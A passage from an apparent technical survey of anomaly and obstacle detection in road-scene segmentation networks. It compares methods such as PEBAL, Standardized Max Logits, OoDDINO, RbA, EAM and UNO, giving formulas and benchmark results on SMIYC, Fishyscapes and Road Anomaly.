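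In the 2021 SMIYC tests, entropy maximisation ranked first on both tracks by AP and FPR95. On the anomaly track it had an AP of 85.5% and an FPR95 of 15.0%, compared with 28.0% and 72.0% for maximum softmax on the same network design. On the obstacle track it had 85.1% and 0.8%, compared with 15.7% and 16.6%. But with τ at 0.5, it still missed 115 of the 262 anomaly regions and raised 421 false alarms, and it missed 177 of the 388 obstacles. Later methods have scored higher.

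### PEBAL's abstention class

Tian and colleagues objected to mixing in whole COCO photographs because these contain only unknown pixels, which they argued makes training unstable and removes the street context in which real unknown objects appear. Their method, PEBAL, cuts objects out of COCO photographs along their labelled outlines and pastes them into Cityscapes scenes, so one training image contains both a misplaced object and correctly labelled road around it. *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* (2021) also reported that its outlier detector needed pasted patches to work for individual pixels. But pasting can't be necessary in general, because entropy maximisation achieved gains without it.

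PEBAL adds an extra output, K+1, for abstaining from every known class. Written with probabilities, its abstention loss for a known pixel with correct class y is

−log(p_y + p_(K+1) / a).

The network can lower this loss by raising either the probability of the correct class or the probability of abstaining, which is divided by a penalty a. Earlier work on abstention used one fixed value of a, whereas PEBAL computes it for each pixel as the square of the pixel's energy. For the confident pixel in the first table, a is about 100, so an abstention probability of 0.5 counts as only 0.005. For the uncertain pixel, a is 6.5, and the same probability counts as about 0.08. Abstaining therefore lowers the loss more where the known-class logits are low, and training teaches the network to abstain on the pasted pixels.

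A second loss, which Liu and colleagues had introduced for whole images, acts on the energy itself:

max(0, E + 12)² for known pixels

max(0, −6 − E)² for pasted pixels.

The energy loss pushes known pixels to an energy of −12 or below and pasted pixels to −6 or above. A pasted pixel with an energy of −10 has a loss of 16, and one at −2.55 has none. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts this loss with forcing equal probabilities. Three logits of 8 give equal probabilities and therefore maximum entropy, but their energy is −9.1, so the energy loss would still push the logits down.

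Two smaller loss terms encourage neighbouring pixels to have similar energies and discourage large flagged areas. At test time, PEBAL scores each pixel by its energy over the known classes, after slightly blurring the energy map. It uses the abstention output in training but not to compute this score.

Tian and colleagues tested the parts separately on Lost and Found, always with pasted COCO objects:

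| Training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy loss only | 70.2% | 8.9% |
| Abstention with a fixed penalty | 72.7% | 3.8% |
| Energy loss and abstention together | 77.2% | 1.2% |
| Full PEBAL | 78.3% | 0.8% |

The energy score without outlier training had 66.4% and 15.7% on the same set, so most of the improvement is in FPR95, which the choice of formula had hardly changed.

PEBAL retrains only the network's final block, which has 1.3 million parameters, and mean IoU on Cityscapes fell by just 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. PEBAL did worse on the more varied Road Anomaly photographs, with an AP of 45.1% and an FPR95 of 44.6%. These results are much better than plain energy's, but the method still raises far too many false alarms for use in a vehicle.

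### Whether stand-ins teach only what they resemble

A network trained on stand-in outliers may learn to recognise little beyond those objects. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) illustrates this risk with a classifier trained to separate normal points on a plane from outliers. The classifier works well on new outliers when the training outliers cover every direction in which a point can be abnormal, but if they cover only some directions, it fails on outliers from the others.

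This failure may not show up on benchmarks. SMIYC allows any outlier data whose labels differ from the Cityscapes classes, so the training outliers can still overlap with the test objects. COCO and SMIYC's anomaly track both contain many animals. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk acknowledge a similar overlap in their tests, where dogs are among the unknown objects and cats are among the training outliers.

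They also tried using the void regions of Cityscapes as outliers instead of COCO. The network became better at detecting void objects in new Cityscapes images, but its AP on Lost and Found fell from 46% to 17% because entropy rose on many known pixels as well as on the obstacles. They concluded that the void regions were too uniform and too specific to one dataset. Bevandić (2019) had made a similar point in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* and proposed using a very diverse outlier set. That paper was responding to another group's poor average results, which included training on handwritten digits.

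But variety cannot be the whole explanation. Tian and colleagues trained PEBAL with randomly chosen fractions of COCO's 80 classes and averaged six runs for each. AP on the real Fishyscapes images was 53.6% with a single class and 57.9% with three quarters of the classes, compared with 16.1% for plain energy. Some of the chosen classes, such as dining tables and laptops, hardly ever appear on roads, so the network must have learned something more general than the look of one object. It may have partly learned to detect traces of pasting, but these cannot explain a gain on photographs of real obstacles. The void regions may instead have failed because they include distant and half-hidden things that look much like known classes, so training on them makes the network more uncertain about ordinary scenery.

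Laskar and colleagues ran a more recent check on ISSU, testing three methods with and without outlier data. All three used newer networks that classify whole regions and were trained on Indian road scenes. Each cell gives AP and FPR95 in per cent.

| Method | Still images, without | Still images, with | Dashcam video, without | Dashcam video, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 75.7 / 73.4 | 79.1 / 3.9 | 36.5 / 94.9 | 37.7 / 29.4 |
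| EAM | 77.1 / 5.9 | 76.8 / 4.2 | 45.2 / 92.9 | 38.7 / 91.4 |
| PEBAL | 69.9 / 9.2 | 64.5 / 4.4 | 32.4 / 92.6 | 23.6 / 24.7 |

Outlier data lowered FPR95 in all six comparisons, sometimes by a large margin, but it raised AP only for RbA and lowered it for EAM and PEBAL on both sets. These newer networks already detect most unknown pixels without outlier data, and the extra training mainly helps with the hardest ones. Averages over all objects can't show whether those pixels belong to objects that resemble the training outliers, so the objection still applies, though less strongly.

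Laskar and colleagues also trained RbA on Cityscapes and tested it on the Indian still images. Outlier data helped here too, raising AP from 43.3% to 56.4% and lowering FPR95 from 97.3% to 80.7%. But catching 95% of the unknown pixels still meant wrongly flagging about four in five known ones.

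## Reducing false alarms at object edges and in ambiguous regions

Uncertainty scores flag many known pixels along with the unknown ones, and these false alarms tend to cluster. In *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) single out the borders between objects, where segmentation networks give uncertain predictions even when the classes on both sides are known. A parked car can therefore appear as a bright outline in the anomaly map. Engineers can remove such outlines by correcting each pixel's score or by judging whole regions and objects, but both approaches can also delete a real obstacle that covers only a few pixels.

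### Why scores rise where two classes meet

A network classifies each pixel partly by the area around it. At the edge of a car, this area contains both car and road, so the features (the numbers the network computes from the image) are a mixture typical of neither class.

The network also computes its deep features on a coarser grid than the image. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used a network with one set of deep features for every 8 × 8 pixels. Such a network interpolates, or fills in values between grid points, to give every pixel its logits. Suppose a grid point on the road has a logit of 12 for road and 2 for car, and the next point, on the car, has the reverse. Halfway between them, both logits are 7. The top probability drops from almost 1 to 0.5 and the maximum logit from 12 to 7, so the anomaly scores based on maximum softmax, entropy, maximum logit and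 energy all rise even though nothing unknown is in view.

Inconsistent labels have a similar effect. Annotators trace outlines by hand and may miss the true edge by a pixel or two. If they label similar edge pixels car half the time and road the other half, the usual training loss is lowest when the network gives each class a probability of one half, so the network learns to be unsure at edges.

### Similar classes and odd road surfaces

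Uncertainty can also fill the inside of a region, as when a network cannot clearly distinguish bus from truck across a whole vehicle. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds two causes. A single class can contain very different parts, such as a car's windscreen, door and tyres, and some classes, such as bicycle, are rare in the training images. Cleaning up edges does little in these cases because the uncertain pixels are surrounded by other uncertain pixels.

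Paint, shadows, puddles and patches of new asphalt are still part of the road, but they look unlike most of the road in the training images. When the network flags these areas, it may not be confusing road with another class. In SMIYC's obstacle track, Chan and colleagues label such areas "not obstacle", so flagging them counts as a false alarm.

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses depth to remove false alarms on lane markings, manhole covers and textured asphalt. The method outlines the road with SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, and treats uncertain areas within it as possible obstacles. A second network estimates depth from the same image, and the method compares each candidate's depth with that of the ring of road around it. It drops candidates whose depth differs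 too little, because paint, unlike a crate, lies flat on the road. The check is probably weakest for low objects, such as a length of pipe.

### Standardized Max Logits

Some false alarms arise because the same threshold is applied to every class. Jung and colleagues found that the maximum logit typically falls in a different range for each predicted class. An unknown object labelled road can therefore have a higher maximum logit than a real train, and so appear more normal.

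Their method, Standardized Max Logits (SML), first measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the maximum logit for each class, using the training pixels that the network assigns to that class. For a new pixel with maximum logit L and predicted class c, it computes

S = (L − μ_c) / σ_c.

The anomaly score is −S. Suppose a mattress pixel labelled as road has a logit of 15, and road pixels have a mean logit of 20 with a deviation of 2. A pixel on a real pole has a logit of 7, and pole pixels have a mean logit of 8 with a deviation of 3.

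| Pixel | Maximum logit | Raw anomaly score | Standardised anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress labelled road | 15 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Pole labelled pole | 7 | −7 | 0.33 |

With raw logits, any threshold that flags the mattress also flags the pole. After standardisation, a threshold of 2 flags only the mattress. But a patch of real asphalt with a logit of 15 would also score 2.5, so standardisation doesn't prevent false alarms on odd road surfaces.

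Two further steps adjust scores using neighbouring pixels. Iterative boundary suppression marks a band of pixels within eight horizontal and vertical steps, counted together, of a change in predicted class. It replaces each score at the outside of the band with the average of the adjacent scores beyond it, narrows the band by two pixels and repeats, for four rounds in total. Where a car meets the road, for example, scores from the middle of each spread towards the edge between them. Dilated smoothing then replaces each pixel's score with a weighted average over a 7 × 7 grid centred on it, with grid points six pixels apart and nearer pixels given more weight.

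Jung and colleagues tested the steps on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images:

| Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| SML | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| SML and boundary suppression | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| SML and dilated smoothing | 36.0% | 15.7% |
| All three steps | 36.6% | 14.5% |

Standardisation accounts for almost all of the fall in FPR95, so differences between classes evidently caused far more false alarms on these images than the two neighbourhood steps could remove. These steps mainly raise AP. Smoothing alone slightly increases FPR95, possibly because it spreads high edge scores into the objects, which is why suppression comes first.

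The order of standardisation matters too. Applying suppression and smoothing to raw maximum logits lowered AP by 1.5 percentage points and raised FPR95 by 2.6. Averaging across a border mixes logits from classes with different ranges, so the result has no clear meaning.

Reducing false alarms preserves much more accuracy on known classes. Jung and colleagues set each method's threshold to catch 95% of the unknown pixels in the Fishyscapes images, then applied it to ordinary Cityscapes scenes. Mean IoU fell from 80.3% to 19.2% with maximum softmax and to 26.2% with the maximum logit, but only to 68.7% with the full SML method. The extra steps increased computing time from 61 to 75 milliseconds per image.

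SML helped less on the varied web photographs of Road Anomaly, where AP rose only from 24.4% to 25.8% and FPR95 fell from 64.9% to 49.7%. This may be partly because the class means and deviations come from the training images. If an unfamiliar road lowers every road logit, all of that road looks anomalous.

### Accepting or discarding whole regions

A method that scores pixels individually cannot use shape to distinguish a thin strip of uncertain pixels along a kerb from a compact patch in the lane. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk therefore supplemented their entropy-trained segmentation network with a meta-classifier, a small model that evaluates the network's output. They flag all pixels above an entropy threshold and group those that touch into regions. The meta-classifier then classifies each region as either containing part of a real unknown object or being a false alarm to discard.

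It uses 83 measurements per region, all computed from the network's probabilities. They include the mean and variance of the entropy, the region's size and position, the predicted classes around it and the ratio of inner pixels to edge pixels. A 10 × 10 square and a strip of 2 × 50 pixels both contain 100 pixels, but the square has 64 inner pixels and the strip has none. Logistic regression combines the measurements x₁ to x₈₃ into a probability that the region is real:

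1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₈₃x₈₃))).

Training sets the constant b and the weights w. The weights show how much each measurement matters. After entropy training, the region's entropy mattered most.

The meta-classifier was tested on the Lost and Found dataset. A region counted as correct if it touched a real object at even one pixel. The table shows the errors before and after the meta-classifier discarded regions, with entropy scaled to a maximum of 1.

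| Entropy threshold | False regions, before | False regions, after | Missed objects, before | Missed objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21,967 | 245 | 99 | 302 |
| 0.3 | 8,068 | 290 | 191 | 308 |
| 0.5 | 1,215 | 145 | 415 | 447 |
| 0.7 | 135 | 21 | 879 | 881 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the meta-classifier removed 96% of the false regions but also discarded the only detections of 117 real objects. Raising the threshold to 0.6 without the meta-classifier was worse, because the network produced a similar number of false regions (327) but missed 613 objects, twice as many as with the meta-classifier at 0.3. Most of the benefit did not depend on entropy training, since the original network without it had 412 false regions and missed 302 objects when combined with a meta-classifier at 0.3.

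These results probably overstate how well the meta-classifier would work on new roads. The team used leave-one-out testing, evaluating each region with a model trained on all the others. Lost and Found consists of closely spaced video frames, as Chan and colleagues point out in their SMIYC paper, so the training regions probably included the same object a moment earlier or later. The evaluation also ignored false alarms away from the road. Unlike SML, the meta-classifier needs real unknown objects as training examples.

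### Finding objects before judging pixels

A meta-classifier can discard a region but can't correct its outline. *Objectomaly* (2025) notes that pixel-level uncertainty tends to produce fragmented regions with poor boundaries. Mask models address this inside the segmentation network by classifying whole regions, and *RbA Segmenting Unknown Regions Rejected by All* (2023) reports less uncertainty at class borders as a result. Two methods from 2025 instead add an object detector.

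In *OoDDINO*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that no single threshold suits a whole image, because a low one flags too much background and a high one leaves holes in real objects. OoDDINO takes pixel scores from an existing method and boxes from Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions. They trained the detector further on synthetic anomalies and gave it three extra inputs: the predicted classes, the entropy and a second map of the network's confidence. Two small networks then choose one threshold for pixels inside the boxes and another for those outside. For example, if the thresholds are 0.5 inside and 0.7 outside, a score of 0.6 is enough to flag a pixel inside a box but not one outside.

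On SMIYC, the team added OoDDINO to RbA and to RPL, another method that scores pixels individually. Each cell shows the result in per cent, first without OoDDINO and then with it.

| Track and base method | AP | FPR95 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly, RPL | 83.4 → 87.3 | 11.7 → 7.8 | 30.1 → 56.1 |
| Anomaly, RbA | 90.9 → 85.6 | 11.6 → 7.7 | 46.8 → 54.9 |
| Obstacle, RPL | 85.9 → 94.1 | 0.6 → 0.06 | 56.6 → 86.5 |
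| Obstacle, RbA | 91.8 → 94.5 | 0.5 → 0.05 | 60.9 → 89.9 |

FPR95 on the obstacle track fell to about a tenth of its former value, and F1 rose in all four comparisons. But RbA's AP fell on the anomaly track, and its average sIoU there dropped from 55.7% to 46.2%, so the final regions matched the real anomalies less closely.

A separate test shows why lying outside the boxes shouldn't be enough to classify a pixel as normal. When the team used an unmodified Grounding DINO and treated every pixel outside its boxes as normal, RPL's AP on obstacle images fell from 96.9% to 77.1%, and its FPR95 rose from 0.09% to 15.3%. Replacing this rule with two thresholds raised AP to 97.1%, because a pixel outside every box could still be flagged if its score was high enough. RPL's starting scores here differ from its benchmark results, so only comparisons within the test are meaningful.

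DetSeg, the method of Zhu and colleagues, first detects all objects in the scene and then removes the boxes that belong to known classes. The remaining boxes mark possible unknown objects. One version uses them to filter the false alarms of an existing pixel-level method. The other passes each box to a segmentation model that outlines the object inside, which avoids the search for a pixel threshold. DetSeg also matches objects across video frames to prevent sudden changes in the output. It reduced the FPR95 of earlier methods by up to 37.45%. Its weak point is the removal step, which would discard an unknown object such as a mattress if the detector mistook it for a car.

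Both methods run a detector as well as a segmentation network. Adding OoDDINO to RPL increases the number of parameters from 168 million to 660 million and reduces the speed from 4.6 to 3.5 images per second. At the lower speed, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about four metres between images. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) criticises such multi-stage methods as too slow for vehicles and instead adds a small branch to a single segmentation network.

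### The cost for small and distant obstacles

An obstacle can be large enough to damage a car and still cover very few pixels. With a camera whose focal length is 2,000 pixels, an object 30 cm wide appears 60 pixels wide at 10 metres but only 6 at 100 metres. A car at 100 km/h needs about 92 metres to stop if it reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car must therefore detect the object while the object still looks much like image noise.

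Dilated smoothing is risky for objects of this size. Its grid points are six pixels apart, so if an isolated object is no more than six pixels wide and high, only the central point falls on it. That point has a weight of about 0.16, so if the object scores 5 and the road around it scores 0, smoothing reduces the object's score to 0.8. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing might remove obstacles as small as noise, but they don't report results by object size.

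Varghese and colleagues expand the predicted road area by ten pixels to remove thin false alarms along kerbs and guardrails. They note that a wider expansion removes more of these false alarms but can also hide small obstacles near the road's edge.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues report their detector's mean average precision for boxes by object size. This metric measures how well the detector finds and encloses objects.

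| Test images | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIYC obstacle track | 46.5% | 85.0% | 87.0% |
| SMIYC anomaly track | 45.5% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| Road Anomaly | 49.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |

The detector does about half as well on small objects as on large ones. If it doesn't put a box around an object, the background threshold applies, and the object's score may be too low to pass it. OoDDINO as a whole can still work on small obstacles. On the real Fishyscapes images, it raised RPL's AP from 70.6% to 93.1% and lowered its FPR95 from 2.5% to 0.06%. But these pixel measures don't show how many distant obstacles it missed.

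LARAD adds a branch that uses the surrounding layout and looks for anomalies only in patches with a maximum softmax anomaly score above 0.1. The branch therefore doesn't examine an obstacle that the network labels road with more than 90% probability. LARAD reached an AP of 96.6% on SMIYC's anomaly track, but only 77.8% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, compared with 93.6% for PixOOD. Mu and colleagues attribute this gap to the very small, isolated obstacles in that set.

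A method can also score well on regions while missing objects. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, a method called LR has the best average F1 on Lost and Found, 72.6%, but an FPR95 of 100%. LR appears to be the method from *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2025), which judges segments instead of single pixels. An FPR95 of 100% can arise when a method gives everything outside its chosen segments the same lowest score. If more than 5% of the unknown pixels lie outside those segments, the only threshold that catches 95% of all unknown pixels flags the entire scene.

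## Segmentation models that let every known class decline a region

Smoothing and region filters correct a score after the network has divided each pixel's probability among the known classes. A mask classification network avoids that division. It proposes regions, classifies each as a whole, and can leave a pixel outside all of them. Many methods of this kind build on Mask2Former, a 2022 segmentation network that Shoeb and colleagues found in five of the top seven methods on one benchmark.

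### How Mask2Former scores a pixel

Mask2Former starts from a fixed set of queries, usually 100. A query is a list of numbers that the network learns in training and then adjusts to each image. From each adjusted query, the network computes two outputs:

- a mask, which gives every pixel a membership between 0 and 1
- a class distribution, which divides a probability of 1 among the K known classes and one extra output, "no object".

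Training matches each labelled region, such as all the road in an image, with the query whose outputs fit it best. Queries without a match learn to predict "no object". With 19 classes and 100 queries, most queries go unmatched in every ordinary street scene.

To label a pixel x, the network combines the two outputs. If m_n(x) is the pixel's membership in mask n and P_n(k) is the probability that query n gives to class k, the score for class k is

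L_k(x) = m₁(x) P₁(k) + … + m_N(x) P_N(k).

The sum leaves out "no object", and the known class with the highest score becomes the label.

In a pixel-by-pixel softmax, the known-class probabilities always add up to one. Here, the known-class scores add up to

m₁(x) (1 − P₁(no object)) + … + m_N(x) (1 − P_N(no object)),

which can be close to zero. A mattress pixel may lie outside every mask, or it may lie inside a mask whose query answers "no object". Either way, road, car and person can all score near zero at once. The network would still pick the highest of these tiny scores as its label, so a rejection method has to read the scores before that step.

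Each query still uses a softmax over the known classes and "no object". If the car query outlines a mattress, its probability is split among those options, and the model learned "no object" mostly from queries that had nothing to outline.

### Rejection by every class

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, found that the queries behave much like separate yes-or-no classifiers. When they ran a Cityscapes-trained network on BDD100K images, each class had one query that made most of its confident predictions. They then kept only that query and measured accuracy for its class on Cityscapes. Accuracy hardly changed for most classes but fell for trains, trucks and buses, so rare classes depend on several queries. The experiment tested only known classes, so it doesn't show how queries respond to unknown objects, such as how a car query responds to a deer.

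If each class makes its own decision, an unknown object is whatever all of them reject. RbA, short for "Rejected by All", starts from

p(unknown) = 1 − (σ(L₁) + … + σ(L_K)),

where σ is a function that squashes each score into the range from 0 to 1. Nayal and colleagues chose the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, and dropped the constant 1, which doesn't affect the ranking of pixels:

RbA = −(tanh L₁ + … + tanh L_K).

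A pixel that every class rejects completely gets the highest possible score, 0. The formula does not give a true probability, because the tanh values can sum to more than 1.

The table applies it to a network with three classes. One query gives road a probability of 0.98, and the road pixel has a membership of 0.99 in that query's mask, so the pixel's road score is 0.97.

| Pixel | Road | Car | Person | Maximum logit score | RbA |
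|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | −0.97 | −0.75 |
| Deer outside every mask | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Deer inside the person mask | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | −0.91 | −0.72 |
| Edge between road and car | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.49 | −0.91 |

A threshold of −0.5 flags only the deer outside every mask. RbA misses the deer inside the person query's mask because it scores almost the same as asphalt. Nayal and colleagues report this failure for distant animals, which their network labelled as pedestrians. The network also labelled a toy car in front of the vehicle as a real car, and they suggest that avoiding this mistake may require depth or scale information.

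RbA handles the edge pixel better than the maximum logit does because it adds up the pixel's partial scores for two classes. It also adds up partial scores for an unknown object, which can make the object look known. If a boat scores 0.4 for car and 0.4 for truck, its RbA is −0.76, about as normal as the road. The paper's failure cases include boats and tractors, which resemble known vehicles.

On the same network without outlier training, replacing the maximum logit with RbA mainly reduced false alarms. On Road Anomaly, FPR95 fell from 16.9% to 11.8%, while AP rose only from 77.3% to 78.5%. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, FPR95 fell from 22.1% to 10.6% and AP rose from 58.5% to 61.0%.

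### Adding up certainty across masks

Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023), in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation*, also add up votes, but they measure each query's certainty first. Their score, EAM, is

EAM = −(m₁(x) max P₁(k) + … + m_N(x) max P_N(k)),

where each maximum is taken over the known classes. The maximum logit score instead adds up the masks for each class and takes the maximum afterwards. For the edge pixel in the table, EAM gives −0.98, which matches the middle of the road.

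EAM and RbA differ when a single query splits its probability between classes. Suppose a query outlines a vehicle perfectly and gives bus and truck a probability of 0.5 each. The EAM score is −0.5, while the RbA score is −0.92. EAM's higher score would make it more likely to catch a boat that one query splits between classes, but it could also cause a false alarm on a real bus.

Grcić and colleagues compared several ways of using the same outputs. The figures are AP on the public Fishyscapes images.

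| Evidence used for the score | Lost and Found | Static |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mask membership only | 30.9% | 30.2% |
| Class certainty of the strongest mask only | 3.5% | 44.4% |
| Maximum logit, from masks and classes | 51.2% | 86.2% |
| EAM, from masks and classes | 52.0% | 87.3% |

Using both outputs matters far more than the order in which the formula combines them. As with RbA, EAM improves on the maximum logit most clearly in FPR95, which fell from 28.0% to 20.5% on Lost and Found.

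Raising the number of queries from 19, one for each class, to 100 increased AP on Lost and Found from 33.5% to 52.0% but did not improve FPR95 there. Mean IoU on Cityscapes rose only from 82.8% to 83.5%.

### Masks or a bigger backbone

Mask methods often use a larger backbone (the part of a network that turns the image into features) than older pixel methods, so comparing published results can't show what the masks contribute. Grcić and colleagues isolated the effect of the masks by replacing the mask output with ordinary pixel predictions on the same backbone. The anomaly results are AP and FPR95 in per cent.

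| Backbone | Output | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Fishyscapes Static | Mean IoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | pixels | 1.3 / 64.0 | 9.0 / 42.9 | 79.6% |
| ResNet-50 | masks | 20.8 / 22.7 | 36.7 / 23.8 | 79.4% |
| Swin-L | pixels | 2.5 / 56.7 | 11.5 / 34.8 | 83.2% |
| Swin-L | masks | 52.0 / 20.5 | 87.3 / 2.1 | 83.5% |

Masks help on both backbones, and since accuracy on known classes is almost the same, better segmentation in general can't explain the gain. But the strong results also depend on the larger backbone, as they do for RbA. Before any outlier training, RbA had an AP of 78.5% on Road Anomaly with Swin-B but only 38.1% with ResNet-101, where its FPR95 was 82.7%.

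Shoeb and colleagues consider Swin-L, with about 200 million parameters, too large to be practical for real-time use in a vehicle. They also object that these scores depend on the design of Mask2Former's decoder, so engineers can't simply add them to another segmentation network.

### Attention outside the mask

Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Mask2Anomaly*, tried to improve performance with a small backbone, a ResNet-50 whose weights they kept fixed, by changing how queries attend to the image. Mask2Former updates each query using only the pixels inside the mask that the query predicted one layer earlier. This speeds up training, but an unknown object outside the mask receives little attention. Mask2Anomaly adds a second attention step that covers the pixels outside the mask.

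Rai and colleagues also use contrastive training. They paste COCO objects into Cityscapes scenes and train the network to keep a margin between the scores of known and pasted pixels. At test time, the anomaly score is one minus the highest known-class score.

A final step removes false alarms by class. It keeps the anomaly score inside masks that the network assigns, with more than 95% confidence, to road or to a countable class such as car. It sets the score to zero in the masks of other classes, such as building, vegetation or sky. The step assumes that unknown objects are countable and often on the road, but it can also remove the score of a real unknown object, such as a deer on the verge that the vegetation mask covers.

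*Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, tested ways to combine the class scores and the masks. It got the best results by applying softmax to the class scores and a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, to the masks. Using the raw values of both gave an average AP of just 16.6% and an FPR95 of 91.7% over five test sets.

Rai and colleagues report that the same score works poorly on an unmodified Mask2Former, whereas Grcić and colleagues found that it works well. The backbones may explain the disagreement, since Grcić and colleagues' results were much weaker with ResNet-50. The complete Mask2Anomaly reached an AP of 79.7% and an FPR95 of 13.5% on Road Anomaly, close to what RbA achieved with Swin-B and no outlier training, so better training can apparently partly compensate for a smaller backbone.

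### A separate class for unknown objects

"No object" has two meanings once engineers train it on pasted objects: the query is unused, or it has found something unfamiliar. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, separate the two. Their method, UNO, keeps "no object" for unused queries and adds a negative class for pasted objects. Each query n then has the score

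u_n = P_n(negative) − max P_n(k),

and a pixel's score is m₁(x) u₁ + … + m_N(x) u_N.

Suppose a query outlines a deer and assigns a probability of 0.8 to the negative class and 0.1 to the most likely known class. A deer pixel with a membership of 0.9 scores 0.63. A pixel outside every mask scores about 0, and a confident road pixel scores about −0.97. UNO can therefore use a mask around an unknown object as evidence of that object, whereas RbA relies on low scores for all the known classes.

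Delić and colleagues tested both halves of the score. They trained one version on objects cut from ADE20K, a collection of labelled photographs, and another on patches made by a generative network. These patches resemble the training images but leave the classifier uncertain. Each cell gives AP and FPR95 in per cent, and Lost and Found refers to the public Fishyscapes images.

| Score | Lost and Found, real objects | Road Anomaly, real objects | Lost and Found, artificial patches | Road Anomaly, artificial patches |
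|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-class uncertainty | 74.1 / 4.5 | 66.2 / 8.0 | 71.9 / 8.0 | 70.4 / 9.4 |
| Negative class | 69.0 / 1.6 | 80.4 / 19.8 | 26.6 / 91.1 | 54.2 / 72.3 |
| Both (UNO) | 81.8 / 1.3 | 88.5 / 7.4 | 74.5 / 6.9 | 82.4 / 9.2 |

Adding the uncertainty score and the negative-class score works better than using either alone in every column. The uncertainty score gives false alarms at the edges of known classes, while the negative class flags some known objects, so their mistakes partly cancel. When trained on artificial patches, the negative class detects unknown objects poorly by itself but still improves the combined score.

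Prior2Former, a mask model from 2025, changes the membership values instead. A membership of 0.5 can mean that a pixel lies on a familiar edge or that the network has learned nothing relevant about it. To separate these cases, Prior2Former predicts a beta distribution for each membership, with two parameters, a and b, that act like counts of evidence for and against. The mean, a / (a + b), is 0.5 both when a = b = 50 and when a = b = 1, but the standard deviation is 0.05 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. The model treats the lack of evidence in the second case as a sign of an unknown object. It needs no outlier data. However, the network has to estimate the evidence itself, and could predict high values for a deer that looks like a person.

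### Edges and small objects

Masks reduce noise at edges because the network classifies the car and the road as whole regions, instead of classifying each edge pixel from a mixture of the two surfaces. An edge pixel only has to belong to one region or the other, and when its membership in the road mask falls, its membership in the car mask usually rises. This doesn't always happen, because each mask has its own sigmoid and the memberships don't have to add up to one. If both fall to 0.2, even a summed score makes the edge look unfamiliar.

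*Maskomaly* (2023) treats edges explicitly. It counts pixels outside the masks of all known classes as anomalous, and gives a fixed score to areas where two of these masks overlap. The RbA and EAM papers show the effect at edges in pictures, but their metrics cover whole images.

RbA and EAM can flag a small obstacle even if it has no mask of its own. If no query outlines a piece of pipe but the road mask leaves a hole there, they will flag the pipe because it belongs to no known class. But if the road mask covers the pipe, the pipe scores as road. Small obstacles are at risk of this because Mask2Former computes its masks from features with one grid point for every 4 × 4 pixels, so an obstacle six pixels wide spans only one or two points. Filling in a hole that small also barely changes the training loss for a road mask of several hundred thousand pixels.

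The hidden Fishyscapes tests suggest that this happens often. Without outlier training, EAM had an AP of 76.0% on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static but 9.4% on the real ones of Lost and Found. Unknown pixels are about nine times rarer in Lost and Found, which lowers AP by itself. Delić and colleagues also think mask methods have difficulty there because the objects are small.

A negative class appears to help. On Lost and Found, UNO, which has one, had an AP of 74.8% and an FPR95 of 2.7%, while EAM with outlier training had 63.5% and 39.2%. Both methods used the same backbone and trained on the same two collections of street scenes and on objects from ADE20K.

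### Training with and without outliers

Mask models can learn from pasted objects without a special loss. Grcić and colleagues label the pasted pixels void. Training an ordinary pixel classifier would skip these pixels, but in a mask model they belong to no labelled region, so training penalises any predicted mask that covers them.

Nayal and colleagues do add a loss. For each pasted pixel, it is

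max(0, 5 − RbA)².

Since RbA can't exceed 0, this loss always pushes the known-class scores down. Training updates only the last layers that produce masks and classes, 0.21% of the network's parameters, using objects from 300 COCO images. Mean IoU on Cityscapes stayed at 82.2%, whereas retraining the same layers with PEBAL's loss lowered it to 75.3%. Compared with retraining only those layers, retraining the whole network with the RbA loss lowered AP on Road Anomaly from 85.4% to 76.0% but raised it on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 70.8% to 73.9%.

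The table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent on the two SMIYC tracks. For UNO, "without" means training on artificial patches instead of real objects.

| Method | Anomaly track, without | Anomaly track, with | Obstacle track, without | Obstacle track, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 86.1 / 15.9 | 90.9 / 11.6 | 87.8 / 3.3 | 91.8 / 0.5 |
| EAM | 76.3 / 93.9 | 93.8 / 4.1 | 66.9 / 17.9 | 92.9 / 0.5 |
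| UNO | 96.1 / 2.3 | 96.3 / 2.0 | 89.0 / 0.6 | 93.2 / 0.2 |

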